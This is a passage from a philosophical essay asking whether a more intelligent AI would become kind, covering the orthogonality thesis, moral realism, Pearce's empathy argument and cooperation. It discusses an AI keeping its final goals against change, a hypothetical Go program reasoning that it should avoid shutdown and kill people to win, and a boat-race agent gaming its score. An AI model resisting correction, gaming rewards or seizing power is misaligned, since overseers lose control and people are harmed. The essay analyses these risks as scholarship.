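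The half-hearted agent is perhaps the most worrying. At first it behaves exactly like the considerate one, giving up four cubes to spare others five units of harm. By the definition used here it is kind, since it gives up something it wants for the sake of others. But plan C yields so many cubes that the agent accepts the harm. If an agent subtracts *k* points for each unit of harm, it prefers B to A when *k* is above 0.8, but B to C only when *k* is above 1.88. An agent with *k* between those values behaves well until it gets clever enough to find plan C. An observer who had only seen it choose between A and B could not have predicted this without knowing how much it cared.

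### Why not choose better goals?

A sufficiently advanced machine might be able to rewrite its own goals, but the indifferent agent would have to decide whether to become considerate while it was still indifferent. It would make 100 cubes under plan C if it kept its goal, and only 6 under plan B if it became considerate. Since it cares only about cubes, it would keep its goal.

The considerate agent has the same kind of reason to stay as it is. If it stopped caring about harm, it would choose plan C, which by its present standards is worth 0 instead of 6. Arbital's example is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he can see that people would die if he took it. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, and an agent will drop an instrumental goal when it finds a better way to get what it wants.

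The boy-bird has a more modest hope, that an alien civilisation able to travel between the stars would put the right number of stones in its nests because doing so would take almost none of its resources. People who hope that an indifferent superintelligence would leave us the Earth reason in the same way, since one planet is such a small part of what it could have. But the girl-bird is picturing aliens who don't care about correct nests at all, rather than aliens who care a little but won't spend the resources. If these aliens wanted to add new goals, they would choose from the many that appealed to them.

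An agent would sometimes change its final goals on purpose. Bostrom mentions an agent that others won't trade with because they don't trust it to keep its side of a bargain. If they can inspect its goals, it may gain by making honesty a final goal. An agent might also change its goals because it has a wish about its own wishes, such as the wish to become compassionate. Or it might delete part of its goals to save memory, if that part would hardly ever affect a decision.

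In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) describes a more dramatic case. An AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a weaker one that wants paperclips. It offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise, if the captive will change its final goal to preserving ecosystems. If the captive refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it can find. The captive calculates that accepting will lead to more paperclips, so it agrees. From then on it really cares about ecosystems, though it decided to change by thinking only about paperclips.

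This argument assumes an agent that knows its goals, can foresee the effects of changing them, and controls the change. Humans often meet none of these conditions. People decide to have a child knowing that they will come to love someone they don't yet care about, and Bostrom suggests that we may let our values drift partly because we don't know exactly what they are. An AI in training may be no better placed, since its developers alter it long before it could understand what they are doing. So the argument gives a reason to doubt that a finished superintelligence would reason its way out of indifference, but we can infer much less from it about which goals the machine will have by the time it can defend them.

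### Possible, easy or likely?

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims. The weakest is that a highly intelligent mind could have almost any final goal. The arguments about cubes and Armstrong's engineers support this claim, which is enough to refute the necessity claim.

A stronger claim is that no goal is harder to build into a mind than its own complexity requires. In terms of the length of the computer program needed, this says roughly that

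length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + a constant

The thesis is false if some goals need extra machinery to stop an intelligent mind from abandoning them, or if some goals fit certain kinds of mind better than others. In the comments under the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky suggests testing it by asking whether a paperclip-maker could think at least 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano replies that 99% confidence in the thesis is far too high even if the paperclip-maker only has to be half as efficient, though he would call that weaker version at least very likely.

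Christiano's doubts about the thesis give little reason to expect kind machines. He thinks that if some goals are hard to build into an AI, human values are much more likely to be among them than making paperclips. Perhaps the only thing developers can reliably train an AI to care about is its own sensory inputs, because those are all they can check. The thesis would then be false, but developers might be unable to build a kind superintelligence.

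The strongest of the three claims is that goals are statistically independent of intelligence in the minds people actually build. This does not follow from the other two, because traits can be correlated even when every combination of them is possible. A very tall man could have tiny feet, for example, but tall men usually have big ones. Similarly, if every company with a powerful AI tried hard to make it kind and half succeeded, while makers of simple devices never tried, intelligence and kindness would be correlated among machines. Even Bostrom does not treat all goals as equally likely. He thinks it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. His view is a prediction about what engineers will find easy, and it needs its own evidence.

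Careful supporters of the orthogonality thesis accept this. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the thesis to mean only that training a very capable system does not guarantee any particular final goal, including human welfare. Armstrong thinks it is useful to AI designers mainly as a warning not to rely on intelligence to provide good goals. *If Anyone Builds It* grants that any method of growing an AI will make some preferences easier to instil than others. Yudkowsky and Soares expect today's methods to favour strange and unintended preferences, but they base this on how training works, not on the orthogonality thesis.

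Some critics of the thesis point to how real minds come about. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the story of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic, because it assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. In living things they evolved together, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to doubt that goals and intelligence are independent in evolved minds, but it might still be possible to build a mind that could never have evolved. Values that come with intelligence also need not be kind, since a spider, for example, learns what it needs to know to catch flies.

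### Can a mind question every plan but never its goal?

Vincent Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, suspect that the case for catastrophe uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They set the argument out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
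3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They think the first premise is true of general intelligence, the broad human ability that includes thinking about what to aim for. They think the second is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. Each premise is acceptable when read this way, but the conclusion does not follow because the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. If both premises concern general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because humans do reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. If both concern instrumental intelligence, it is unclear how the machine becomes dangerous, since a chess program, for example, has no information about the world beyond the board.

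Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep asking what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They then imagine an enormously improved program for the board game Go. Those who fear it expect it to work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everybody would improve its chances. They do not expect it to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it should not stab people, since stabbing hurts. But if the program can reason beyond the board about its power supply, it is unclear why it could not reason about these things too.

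Häggström replies that it would not have to stop. A superintelligence could consider whether some things matter more than Go, since we can, but it might not agree that they do. Being intelligent also means not accepting falsehoods, and a very clever machine is less likely than we are to accept them. If "matters more" means "leads to more wins", which is the machine's only standard, then it is false that anything matters more than winning. The machine can still think about other subjects as a means to winning, just as the general questions her battles for the sake of the war. Thinking about the power station helps it to win, and thinking about ethics might too, if it has to deal with people who care about ethics.

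The argument isn't ambiguous, because instrumental intelligence broad enough to plan in the real world is sufficient for both premises. Defining intelligence to exclude the Go machine would not make the machine any less able to rob a bank. A mind can also examine its goal without finding any reason to give it up. Müller and Cannon are right that humans revise their goals, but the thesis only requires that some possible minds would not.

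But Häggström's reply assumes that the machine has a fixed final goal by which it judges everything, and he admits that this makes part of his case somewhat circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip-maker could not broaden its view and see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips had never been its final goal, because it had wanted them only until something worthier came along. That is true by his definition of a final goal, but it leaves open whether a very intelligent mind could have a goal that stayed fixed. He concedes that most of his argument fails if there are moral truths that any such mind would discover and obey.

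### When learning changes what one wants

Fixed goals might also be rare for a reason that has nothing to do with moral truth. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Roko objected that his own mind did not consist of a planner with a goal attached. Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* develops a similar idea into an alternative to orthogonality. She rejects both the claim that giving a mind a goal adds no difficulty beyond the goal's own complexity and diagonality, the view that final goals converge as intelligence grows. She thinks beliefs and values are too entangled to separate, so a mind's values will usually change somewhat as it becomes more intelligent, but different minds need not end up with the same values.

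One of Taylor's reasons is that a goal depends on a mind's picture of the world. Suppose the cube-making mind learns atomic physics. It finds that its smallest cubes are clumps of jiggling atoms with no flat faces, and that some contain a stray atom of iron. The original goal doesn't settle whether these still count, so the mind has to decide, and a cleverer mind faces more such decisions. She knows of no satisfactory general method for carrying old values over into new concepts.

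She also argues that less intelligent minds tend to have inconsistent preferences, and that more intelligent minds correct theirs. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and, after three swaps, have the original drink and three pennies less. A mind clever enough to notice this has a reason to change its preferences. But Bostrom argues that inconsistent beliefs do little harm if nobody is around to exploit them, and that correcting them takes effort. The same applies to preferences, so intelligence probably pushes minds towards consistent ones, but perhaps only weakly.

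A further argument is that different combinations of belief and value can explain the same behaviour. Suppose one agent thinks a wet and a dry summer equally likely, and values a cube at 8 if the summer is wet and 4 if it is dry. Another thinks a wet summer 80% likely, and values a cube at 5 if the summer is wet and 10 if it is dry. Multiplying probability by value gives 4 for wet and 2 for dry in both cases, so the two agents always make the same choices. She reasons that if beliefs change with intelligence and we can't tell beliefs from values, values probably change too. She regards this as weaker than the argument about muddled preferences, and it has a gap, because an observer may be unable to tell beliefs from values even though the machine stores them in separate files.

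Her most interesting argument for this question concerns symmetry. People who think hard about ethics often notice that they have been treating similar cases differently, and they adjust their values to fit. The nurse at the clinic might realise that a frightened man in another country is no less frightened than her own patient, and start sending money abroad. This reasoning would make her kinder because she already cared about her patient. A cube-maker that noticed similar symmetries might realise that a cube in a distant galaxy is worth as much as a cube on Earth, and start building rockets so it could make cubes there too. Noticing symmetries extends whatever concern a mind already has, which supports the conditional tendency claim for minds that start out caring about someone.

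Taylor calls her arguments intuitive rather than mathematically rigorous. They count mainly against the stronger versions of orthogonality, and she basically accepts the argument that we could make paperclips for pay. She roughly guesses that the relation between intelligence and values is about three degrees away from diagonal, which would mean they are very closely linked, though she adds that it is unclear what this number measures. She does not conclude that superintelligent machines would be good. In a comment on her essay, Wei Dai points out that the goals developers give superintelligences matter as much as ever, as long as different superintelligences can end up with different values and we could share only some of those values.

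Häggström, drawing on a suggestion from Armstrong, compares a mind's final goal to a ball that rolls across a landscape as the mind learns and reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the ball can come to rest almost anywhere. If there is a moral truth that no intelligent mind can resist, the landscape slopes down to one point. There may also be a few valleys, some representing kind goals and others not. The outcome would then depend on where the ball starts, and developers would need to start it where it will roll towards a kind goal.

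## Would a more intelligent mind discover that it ought to be kind?

Häggström's landscape with a single low point illustrates an old hope that morality is something a mind can discover, as it can discover that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and that a superintelligence would discover it sooner and more completely than we have. This argument seems to escape the Copernican objection because it starts from what is true, which is the same for every mind, rather than from how human minds happen to work.

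A mind might also learn what other beings feel. If knowing this fully were enough to make it care, then a mind that understood everyone would care about everyone, whether or not there are any moral truths.

### Four conditions

Häggström lists three conditions that must hold for moral knowledge to make a machine act morally. The first is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone wants or believes. The second is that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn these truths. (He calls this moral cognitivism, though philosophers usually use that name for the view that moral judgements are beliefs.) The third is a strong form of moral internalism, the view that anyone who judges an act to be right is thereby at least somewhat motivated to do it. In his version, the knowledge must compel the agent to act. He calls the three conditions together the Moral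 Realism Tall Order. His earlier paper *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) covers moral realism as one of four possible weaknesses in the standard theory of AI goals.

A fourth condition is easy to overlook. What the machine discovers has to be that it should treat beings like us kindly.

Suppose the cube-maker wants to put a smelter where a village stands. If there are no moral truths, it can study what the villagers approve of, but it has no more reason to act on that than we have to put a prime number of stones in a flower bed. If there are moral truths but intelligence doesn't reveal them, it builds the smelter without knowing them. If it learns them but they don't motivate it, it builds the smelter knowing that this is wrong. If it learns and obeys them, it spares the village only if they require it to.

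The argument needs all four conditions to hold, so it is less likely to succeed than any single condition is to hold. Someone who gives each condition an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about a 41% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung cites figures from the largest survey of professional philosophers, conducted in 2020. Among specialists in the foundations of ethics, 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would probably make the share lower. The percentages alone are consistent with any share from about 7% to 41%. None of these numbers is the probability that the views are true, since philosophers can all be wrong.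 But anyone who relies on both views is relying on a combination that most specialists probably don't believe.

### Reasons that don't stop at the village

The best-known argument that reason leads to kindness comes from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. In *The Expanding Circle*, first published in 1981, Singer (2011) argues that altruism began as a genetic drive to protect relatives and members of one's community, but has since become an ethic that people choose consciously and that covers a wider circle of others.

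The argument depends on what happens when people have to justify themselves. Suppose a villager takes more than his share of the grain and his neighbours demand a reason. "Because I want it" won't satisfy them, since every one of them could say the same. He needs a reason that would count for anybody, such as having ill children. But there are ill children in the next valley too. If illness is a reason to get more grain, it is a reason there as well, and he can't limit it to his own village without explaining why the village boundary matters.

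Singer thinks that the same step takes us beyond nation, race and species. In a passage that *Peter Singer on the Expanding Circle* (2004) reproduces, he says that restricting equal consideration to our own species is as arbitrary as restricting it to our own race. He concludes that the circle can justifiably stop expanding only once it includes every being that can feel pleasure or pain. A superintelligence that reasoned this way would include us in its circle. A machine that cared only about other machines would be making the mistake that Singer thinks we make about animals.

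The argument has force for anyone who already gives sincere reasons. But the villager had to justify himself because he lives among equals, who can refuse to share with him next year. A machine far stronger than everyone else need not justify itself to anyone. If it still depends on us, it can give reasons it doesn't believe, as the con artist does when he tells his customer that the monthly deliveries are good value.

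Being consistent is also easier than it looks. An egoist is consistent if she accepts that everybody else may put themselves first too. "Turn everything into cubes" doesn't favour one person over another. What consistency can do is to widen a concern that someone already has, much as Taylor's nurse comes to care about patients in other countries. Singer's villager already loves his own children, and without that the argument would have nothing to widen. (Whether reasoning really did widen human concern over the centuries is a question for historians, and the argument could be a good one even if it seldom persuaded anybody.)

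### Would it find moral truths as it finds mathematical ones?

A more direct argument doesn't depend on there being neighbours. A machine able to outwit humanity would have to know calculus, and it would know that a bachelor can't be married. Nobody can observe numbers or impossibilities, but a mind that reasons well enough learns about both. If moral truths exist, it would be odd if the same mind couldn't learn about them too.

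Our ability to imagine a brilliant machine that cares only about paperclips may be very weak evidence about what a brilliant machine would be like. We can also imagine a genius who gets everything right except that he denies evolution, and a few people come close. But nobody would predict that a mind vastly cleverer than any human would deny evolution, because the ability to reason doesn't normally leave out one subject. Humans might even be a precedent, because we can use brains that evolution shaped for leaving offspring to conclude that some of our inherited reactions, such as disgust at people who look different, are no guide to right and wrong.

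This is a good reply to anyone who thinks moral truths would be unknowable because we can't weigh or measure them, but it is less convincing as a prediction about machines. An engineer who gets her calculus wrong will find out when the bridge falls down, and in pure mathematics, mathematicians can often expose a false claim by deriving a contradiction from it. The principle that suffering matters only when it happens to members of one's own group is horrible, but it doesn't contradict itself, and no physical failure would show that it is wrong. A mind that removed every inconsistency from its moral views could therefore end up with any of many consistent moralities, depending on where it began.

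A defender can say that reasoning does more than put our existing values in order, and that we simply see some things, such as that agony is bad. That may be right, but the Copernican objection applies here too. Everyone who reports seeing that agony is bad has also been in pain, so it is hard to tell how much of what they see comes from intelligence. A mind that had never felt anything might not see it at all.

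A contributor to *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's work, leans toward accepting one version of the argument from moral truth but considers it uncertain because there are decent objections to both realism and internalism.

Parfit describes a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, though he has no false beliefs. He knows that the operation will hurt more on Tuesday than on Wednesday, that he is the one who will feel it, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. He has nothing left to find out, so if he is still irrational, this kind of irrationality isn't ignorance, and more knowledge need not cure it. Defenders might argue that if we can see that his indifference is irrational, a superintelligence with the same quirk would presumably see it too and get over it, but the example gives no reason to expect that greater knowledge would change what it cares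 about. Counting sensible values as part of intelligence would only make the defenders' conclusion true by definition.

### Knowing what is right and not caring

Suppose that a machine does learn the moral truth. Dung discusses two arguments for thinking that it would then behave well.

One of them starts from the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that moral learning and other learning depend on each other. A girl who learns to notice when her friend has gone quiet is learning about people and about kindness at the same time. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. He thinks that responsiveness to what matters morally might be so deeply part of general intelligence that it would be hard to remove without damaging the rest. If he is right, the ordinary ways of building a superintelligence might produce a moral one, which would support the general tendency claim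 even if the necessity claim is false. He doesn't say that an immoral superintelligence is impossible.

Dung replies that this confuses moral reasoning with final goals. A superintelligence could write excellent papers on ethics and still, like the cube-maker, have no motive to give up its goal.

The reply works if what comes with intelligence is skill at answering moral questions. But Railton's "responsiveness" could involve more than that. Perhaps the girl notices the silence because she is fond of her friend, and a girl who wasn't fond of anybody would have learned less about people. If so, caring would be part of how a mind becomes intelligent, and we couldn't answer Railton by separating the two afterwards. Dung recognizes this and says that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, one would have to show that having or learning certain abilities requires certain final goals. He leaves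 open whether a system could learn to handle the whole range of complicated real-world tasks regardless of what it was rewarded for.

For simpler abilities, some evidence supports him. In reinforcement learning, designers can reward almost any outcome, and the system gets better at producing it as long as the rewards aren't too rare. Systems that play video games often find ways to score without playing as intended. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes an AI that was meant to win a boat race and received points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to go in a circle, hitting the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, set itself on fire and never finished the race, but it scored more than the agents that followed the course. However, an AI steering a boat in a video game doesn't have to understand anyone, so this example hardly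 tests Railton's idea.

Dung also considers the objection that people reflect on their final goals and change them. He answers that a machine's final goal might be less like a person's career than like our drive for food or oxygen, which nobody gives up after thinking it over. A hunger striker refuses food for the sake of something else, but she still gets hungry. This is a coherent picture of one possible machine, but we can't infer from it how many real machines will resemble it.

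### The professor who doesn't mean it

The other argument relies on internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate whoever makes them. If that is true, a superintelligence that knew the moral truth would be motivated to act on it.

Many internalists hold a view too weak for this purpose. Some think that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence may be neither. Some think that other motives can override the moral one. The half-hearted agent in the cubes example cared about harm but still chose the plan that made 100 cubes and hurt a great many people. Dung nevertheless grants his opponents a strong version of internalism, on which anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it.

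A professor of moral philosophy might give superb advice and feel no inclination to follow any of it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but say she isn't sincerely judging that she ought to keep her promises. Perhaps she uses "ought" only to report what other people call right, or perhaps she doesn't fully possess the concept. On either explanation, she doesn't lack intelligence. A superintelligence might likewise say that killing is wrong and then turn everybody into paperclips. Internalism allows for this, and implies only that the machine wasn't making a genuine moral judgement, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting."

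So internalism supports the idea that intelligent machines will be kind much less than it seemed to. If internalism is false, a mind can know what is right and not care. If it is true, a mind that doesn't care isn't making real moral judgements, however much it knows. But this only restricts what counts as a moral judgement, and doesn't imply that intelligence will make a mind care.

Getting from moral truth to kind behaviour requires the stronger claim that any mind able to plan well enough will eventually make the kind of moral judgements that motivate it. This claim isn't obviously false, and it is close to what the young Yudkowsky took for granted when he thought of "should" as a compulsion. But it is about what causes minds to care, so a theory of what the word "judgement" means can't establish it.

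### What if the truth has no place for us?

Hendrycks thinks it quite possible that AIs will become more moral as they learn to reason, citing Singer's widening circle. He would not stake humanity's future on this, partly because nobody knows what a correct morality would require. Philosophers disagree about it, and so do cultures. Many Westerners think arranged marriages are unethical, while many people in India are shocked that Westerners find it acceptable to put their parents in a retirement home.

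Hendrycks asks how humans would fare under some of the leading moral theories. Utilitarians want to maximise the total pleasure of all beings that can feel. A powerful utilitarian AI might conclude that humans take up too much space and energy, and that replacing us with happy AIs would produce more pleasure. A follower of Immanuel Kant would treat every being capable of reason as an end and never merely as a means. Hendrycks says a Kantian AI could not lie to us or kill us, but it need not care whether we flourish. This is a little unfair to Kant, who thought we also have a duty to help others, though he left us a lot of room to decide whom to help and how much.

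John Rawls proposed that we choose the rules of society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who we will be. He thought that people would then protect whoever ends up worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi thought that they would aim for the highest average. Suppose one society gives 99 of its members a life worth 10 and the remaining member a life worth 1, while another gives all 100 a life worth 9. Rawls would choose the second society, where nobody falls below 9. Harsanyi would choose the first, where the average is 9.91. If machines are the 99 and we are the remaining one, Rawls's choice would be better for us. But Hendrycks points out that people who imagine themselves behind the veil rarely consider that they might turn out to be a cow. Machines might likewise leave us out of the agreement, so even Rawls's rule might not protect us.

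Häggström recalls a starker case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Suppose that pleasure is the only thing of value, and that a superintelligence knows this and acts on it. It should convert as much matter as it can into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. A human brain is surely not that arrangement, so the machine would turn our atoms into hedonium. All three of Häggström's conditions hold here, yet the machine would kill us, even though it isn't selfish and cares only about how beings feel.

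Bostrom suggests a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way while hedonium fills the other hundred billion galaxies. This would reduce the amount of hedonium by roughly one part in a hundred billion. But a machine that had to do what was best would not accept even that small a loss. The compromise is possible only if people can choose the machine's values, and they could not do so if every intelligent mind had to obey the moral truth.

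These cases show that the correct morality could be bad for us, but they don't make it likely. Most moral views that people take seriously forbid killing someone to make room for a happier replacement, which is some evidence that the true one does too. That evidence is weaker because the views all come from humans, who would be the ones replaced. Dung notes that if our extinction really were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. That may be right, but people who hope that superintelligence will be kind to them usually also hope to survive.

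Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but thinks we should give it some probability, which lowers the estimated risk from AI without eliminating it. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% if moral truth doesn't influence how machines act, and the chance that all four conditions hold at 25%. If catastrophe is impossible when all four hold, her estimate should fall from 40% to 30%.

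### Pearce's mind that feels everything

Pearce thinks that a sufficiently intelligent mind would be benevolent, and his argument does not need moral realism. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, describes a "full-spectrum superintelligence", which understands how the world behaves and also how it feels to every creature that feels anything. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A full-spectrum superintelligence represents other minds accurately.
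2. To represent a pain accurately, a mind has to capture how the pain feels, as well as what causes it and what it makes the sufferer do.
3. Pain feels bad, so a mind that fully captures it will be disturbed by it and want it to stop.
4. It is a mistake to give one's own feelings extra weight just because they are one's own, and such a mind would not make this mistake.
5. So it would no more hurt someone else for no reason than you would hold your own hand in a flame.

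Pearce finds a hint of such a mind in mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which someone who sees you cut your finger may feel a stab of pain herself. He imagines a mind with a perfected version of this ability, extended to every kind of feeling.

Pearce raises the objection that some sociopaths do well in IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but don't care. He answers that a mind can represent something more or less fully. In his view, someone who knows that a victim is suffering, but not what the suffering is like, has failed to grasp a real feature of the world. He thinks ordinary people fail in the same way, though less badly, and that by the standards of a full-spectrum mind we may all be "quasi-sociopaths".

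### Copernicus on the side of compassion

The fourth step of Pearce's argument is itself Copernican. In his collected comments from an online debate, *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), he writes that each of us seems to be the centre of the universe, with the world arranged around our own body. Natural selection gave us this illusion because it helped our genes spread. Science has already taken us a long way from geocentrism, he says, and our idea of rational choice should catch up.

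Pearce's example is Jane, who wants a burger. The cow has a much stronger preference not to have its throat cut, but Jane feels only her own preference, so she acts on it. Jill weighs the two preferences by their strength and doesn't eat the burger. Pearce thinks Jill is more rational. He also imagines both women as slave-owners who know that their slaves want freedom more than they want comfort for themselves. Only Jill frees her slaves.

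Both sides of the dispute about kindness appeal to Copernicus. The Copernican objection is that we shouldn't treat the human mind as the model for every mind. Pearce warns each of us not to treat our own mind as the only one that counts. We could accept both points. They conflict only when Pearce applies his to minds in general, because he then has to assume that other minds start out as we do, with feelings of their own that matter to them.

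Pearce's best argument against Jane is about retirement savings. Jill doesn't raid hers, even though she can't now feel what being destitute in old age would be like. If it were rational to ignore preferences one can't feel, it would be rational for her to spend all her savings now. So Jane can't justify ignoring the cow's preferences by saying that she doesn't feel its terror.

This rules out that excuse, but Jane might instead be saving because the pensioner will be her. She can agree that the cow's preference is stronger and that nothing in physics singles her out, and still care more about herself. A father who buys shoes for his own daughter rather than for another child doesn't believe that the universe revolves around her. His preference may be narrow, and perhaps even wrong, but it isn't a false belief that a better understanding of the world would correct.

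There is also more than one way to be impartial. Suppose an agent scores an outcome by multiplying each being's welfare *u* by a weight *w* and adding up the results:

score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*u*<sub>n</sub>

If nobody is special, everyone should get the same weight, but that weight could be one, as it is for Jill, or zero, as it is for the cube-maker. The cube-maker gives itself zero weight too, and would melt down its own casing if that made more cubes in the long run, so it has no egocentric illusion to lose.

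Pearce's argument works only if a mind already gives some weight to at least one being's feelings. A creature that minds its own toothache does, and if it wants to weigh everyone's feelings equally, it must either give more weight to the feelings of others or take its own toothache less seriously. For creatures like that, including us, he may well be right that clearer thinking tends towards compassion, but this tendency would depend on starting with feelings that matter to oneself.

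### Can you understand pain without feeling it?

An anaesthetist who has never had an operation can predict how much it would hurt a patient to wake up halfway through one. A superintelligence could predict every wince and plea, and what the patient would later write about it. Pearce would say that the superintelligence still didn't understand the pain. He compares this to our knowledge of bats, since we can work out how they navigate by echoes without knowing what the echoes are like for them.

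Even if he is right that the machine is missing something, none of its plans would fail as a result, because it can already predict everything the patient will say and do. By the definition used here, it is no less intelligent than a machine that feels the pain, and it feels nothing that would disturb it.

Perhaps a very detailed model of a suffering person would suffer too, but its suffering would not have to affect what the machine did. The model might be in agony in one part of the system while another part went on choosing actions by counting cubes, and the number of smelters would stay the same.

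G. Gordon Worley III makes a related point in a comment on an extract from Pearce's essay *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* He thinks Pearce assumes that a superintelligence would understand others as humans do, by reusing the machinery with which it models itself. Worley sees no reason to expect the kind of empathy Pearce describes without that shared machinery. If Worley is right, Pearce has projected a human way of understanding other minds onto minds in general, which is the mistake described in the Copernican objection.

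Pearce's argument could also require an intelligent mind to adopt goals that have nothing to do with kindness. A hypothetical alien might find the sight of a paperclip as wonderful as we find relief from agony. If fully understanding an experience means sharing the wants that go with it, anyone who fully understood the alien would have to start making paperclips. Pearce isn't sure that such a feeling is possible, or even that the idea makes sense. He admits that he is "floundering" when he asks how a mind with both kinds of feeling would choose between them.

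### Wanting the pain to stop

A superintelligence that felt our pain exactly as we do might still not be kind. A woman with mirror-touch synaesthesia who comes across a road accident can stop her own pain by helping the injured or by looking away. If all she wants is to stop hurting, other people's relief is only a means to hers, and she will help them only when that is the easiest way to get it. A superintelligence with the same motive could end its pain by helping us, by numbing itself to our feelings or by killing us all in our sleep.

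Pearce could answer that a mind that numbed itself would understand less than before, and so would no longer be a full-spectrum superintelligence. This is true, but it would stop the machine from numbing itself only if the machine wanted to remain one.

The sadist presents a different problem, because he seeks out the suffering that is supposed to repel anyone who understands it. Pearce replies that a sadist who finds someone's panic enjoyable has misrepresented it, since panic is not enjoyable. He compares the sadist to a woman who finds everything funny, even her own child drowning, because electrodes are stimulating her brain. The comparison seems right for some sadists. But a bully's pleasure usually depends on being right about what his victim feels. He wants her to be really frightened, and learning that she was enjoying herself would spoil his fun.

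Some of Pearce's own remarks suggest that understanding and good will don't always go together. He asks whether it is better to disarm a hostile person with civics lessons or with a tablet of MDMA (ecstasy), which would make him affectionate. The tablet presumably doesn't teach him much about other people in an hour. Pearce also warns that oxytocin, a hormone that encourages trust, can make people less friendly to outsiders because it ties them more closely to their own group. He even expects that if ordinary people could read each other's minds, most personal relationships would end in bitterness. He blames the ill-natured thoughts that evolution has left us with, which a better mind would not have. But then the better mind's kindness would depend largely on its lack of ill nature, and Pearce would need another argument to show that every superintelligence is free of ill nature.

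### Friendly by definition?

Pearce lists six abilities that a full-spectrum superintelligence must have. It has to:

- combine its perceptions into a single picture of the world;
- have a self, or something that does the same job;
- take other minds' perspectives;
- tell the important from the trivial;
- find its way around many different states of consciousness;
- be good at the logical and mathematical tasks that IQ tests measure.

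Pearce writes, "Full-spectrum intelligence is friendly intelligence." His definition already includes an unbiased grasp of everyone's perspective and a correct sense of what matters, so it is hard to see how such an intelligence could be unfriendly. But a machine that doesn't meet this definition could still turn the Earth into paperclips.

He could say the same about his opponents. In *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* he accepts that one can define "rational" so that Jane counts as more rational than Jill, but asks why we should. The question is fair, and his broader definition may well describe something more worth having than skill at getting what one wants. But people who fear superintelligence are worried about what it will be able to do. A reply beneath the extract from Pearce's essay accepts this. It distinguishes full-spectrum intelligence from causal power and allows that an AI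 that feels nothing could still take over the world.

Pearce doesn't disagree. He thinks that ordinary digital computers are "zombies", without consciousness, and that one of them might convert all the world's matter into bliss or misery with no insight into what it was doing. He expects benevolence mainly from our own descendants, after they have edited their genes and improved their brains. Most AI researchers don't share his theory of consciousness, which appeals to quantum physics, but if he is right about it, his argument gives us no reason to expect kindness from AI that runs on ordinary computers.

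He also doesn't expect these benevolent minds to leave us alone. He finds it unclear why they would want "omnivorous killer apes" to remain on Earth in their present form, given how we treat other animals. He thinks they would never wantonly hurt us, but might rearrange each of us into a "blissful smart angel". People who don't want to be changed would have to hope that these minds also care about what humans want.

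## Does cooperation pay well enough to make intelligent minds treat others well?

A mind that wants only cubes may ignore moral truth and feel nobody's pain, but it could still leave the village standing if the villagers mined titanium for it. Its cooperation would be strategic rather than kind, as the shopkeeper's honesty is with his regular customer, but the villagers might not mind as long as it lasted.

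The hope is that intelligence makes cooperation last. A waiter who thinks only about tonight may pocket a colleague's tip, while one who thinks about the next five years sees that he'll have to work beside that colleague. Hume argues in *Of Political Society* that people would never have needed government if they all had the sagacity to see how much they gain from justice in the long run and the strength of mind to act on it. A superintelligence would presumably have that sagacity.

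### Two builders and a town

The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* describes two construction firms that bid for a town's building contracts. If both bid high, each earns 3. If one bids low while the other bids high, the low bidder earns 5 and the other earns nothing. If both bid low, each earns 1. With only one contract on offer, bidding low is better whatever the other firm does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both bid low and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each, a situation known as the prisoner's dilemma.

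If more contracts may follow, a firm can base its bids on what the other firm did before. The harshest such strategy is the "grim trigger", in which a firm bids high until the other bids low, and then bids low forever.

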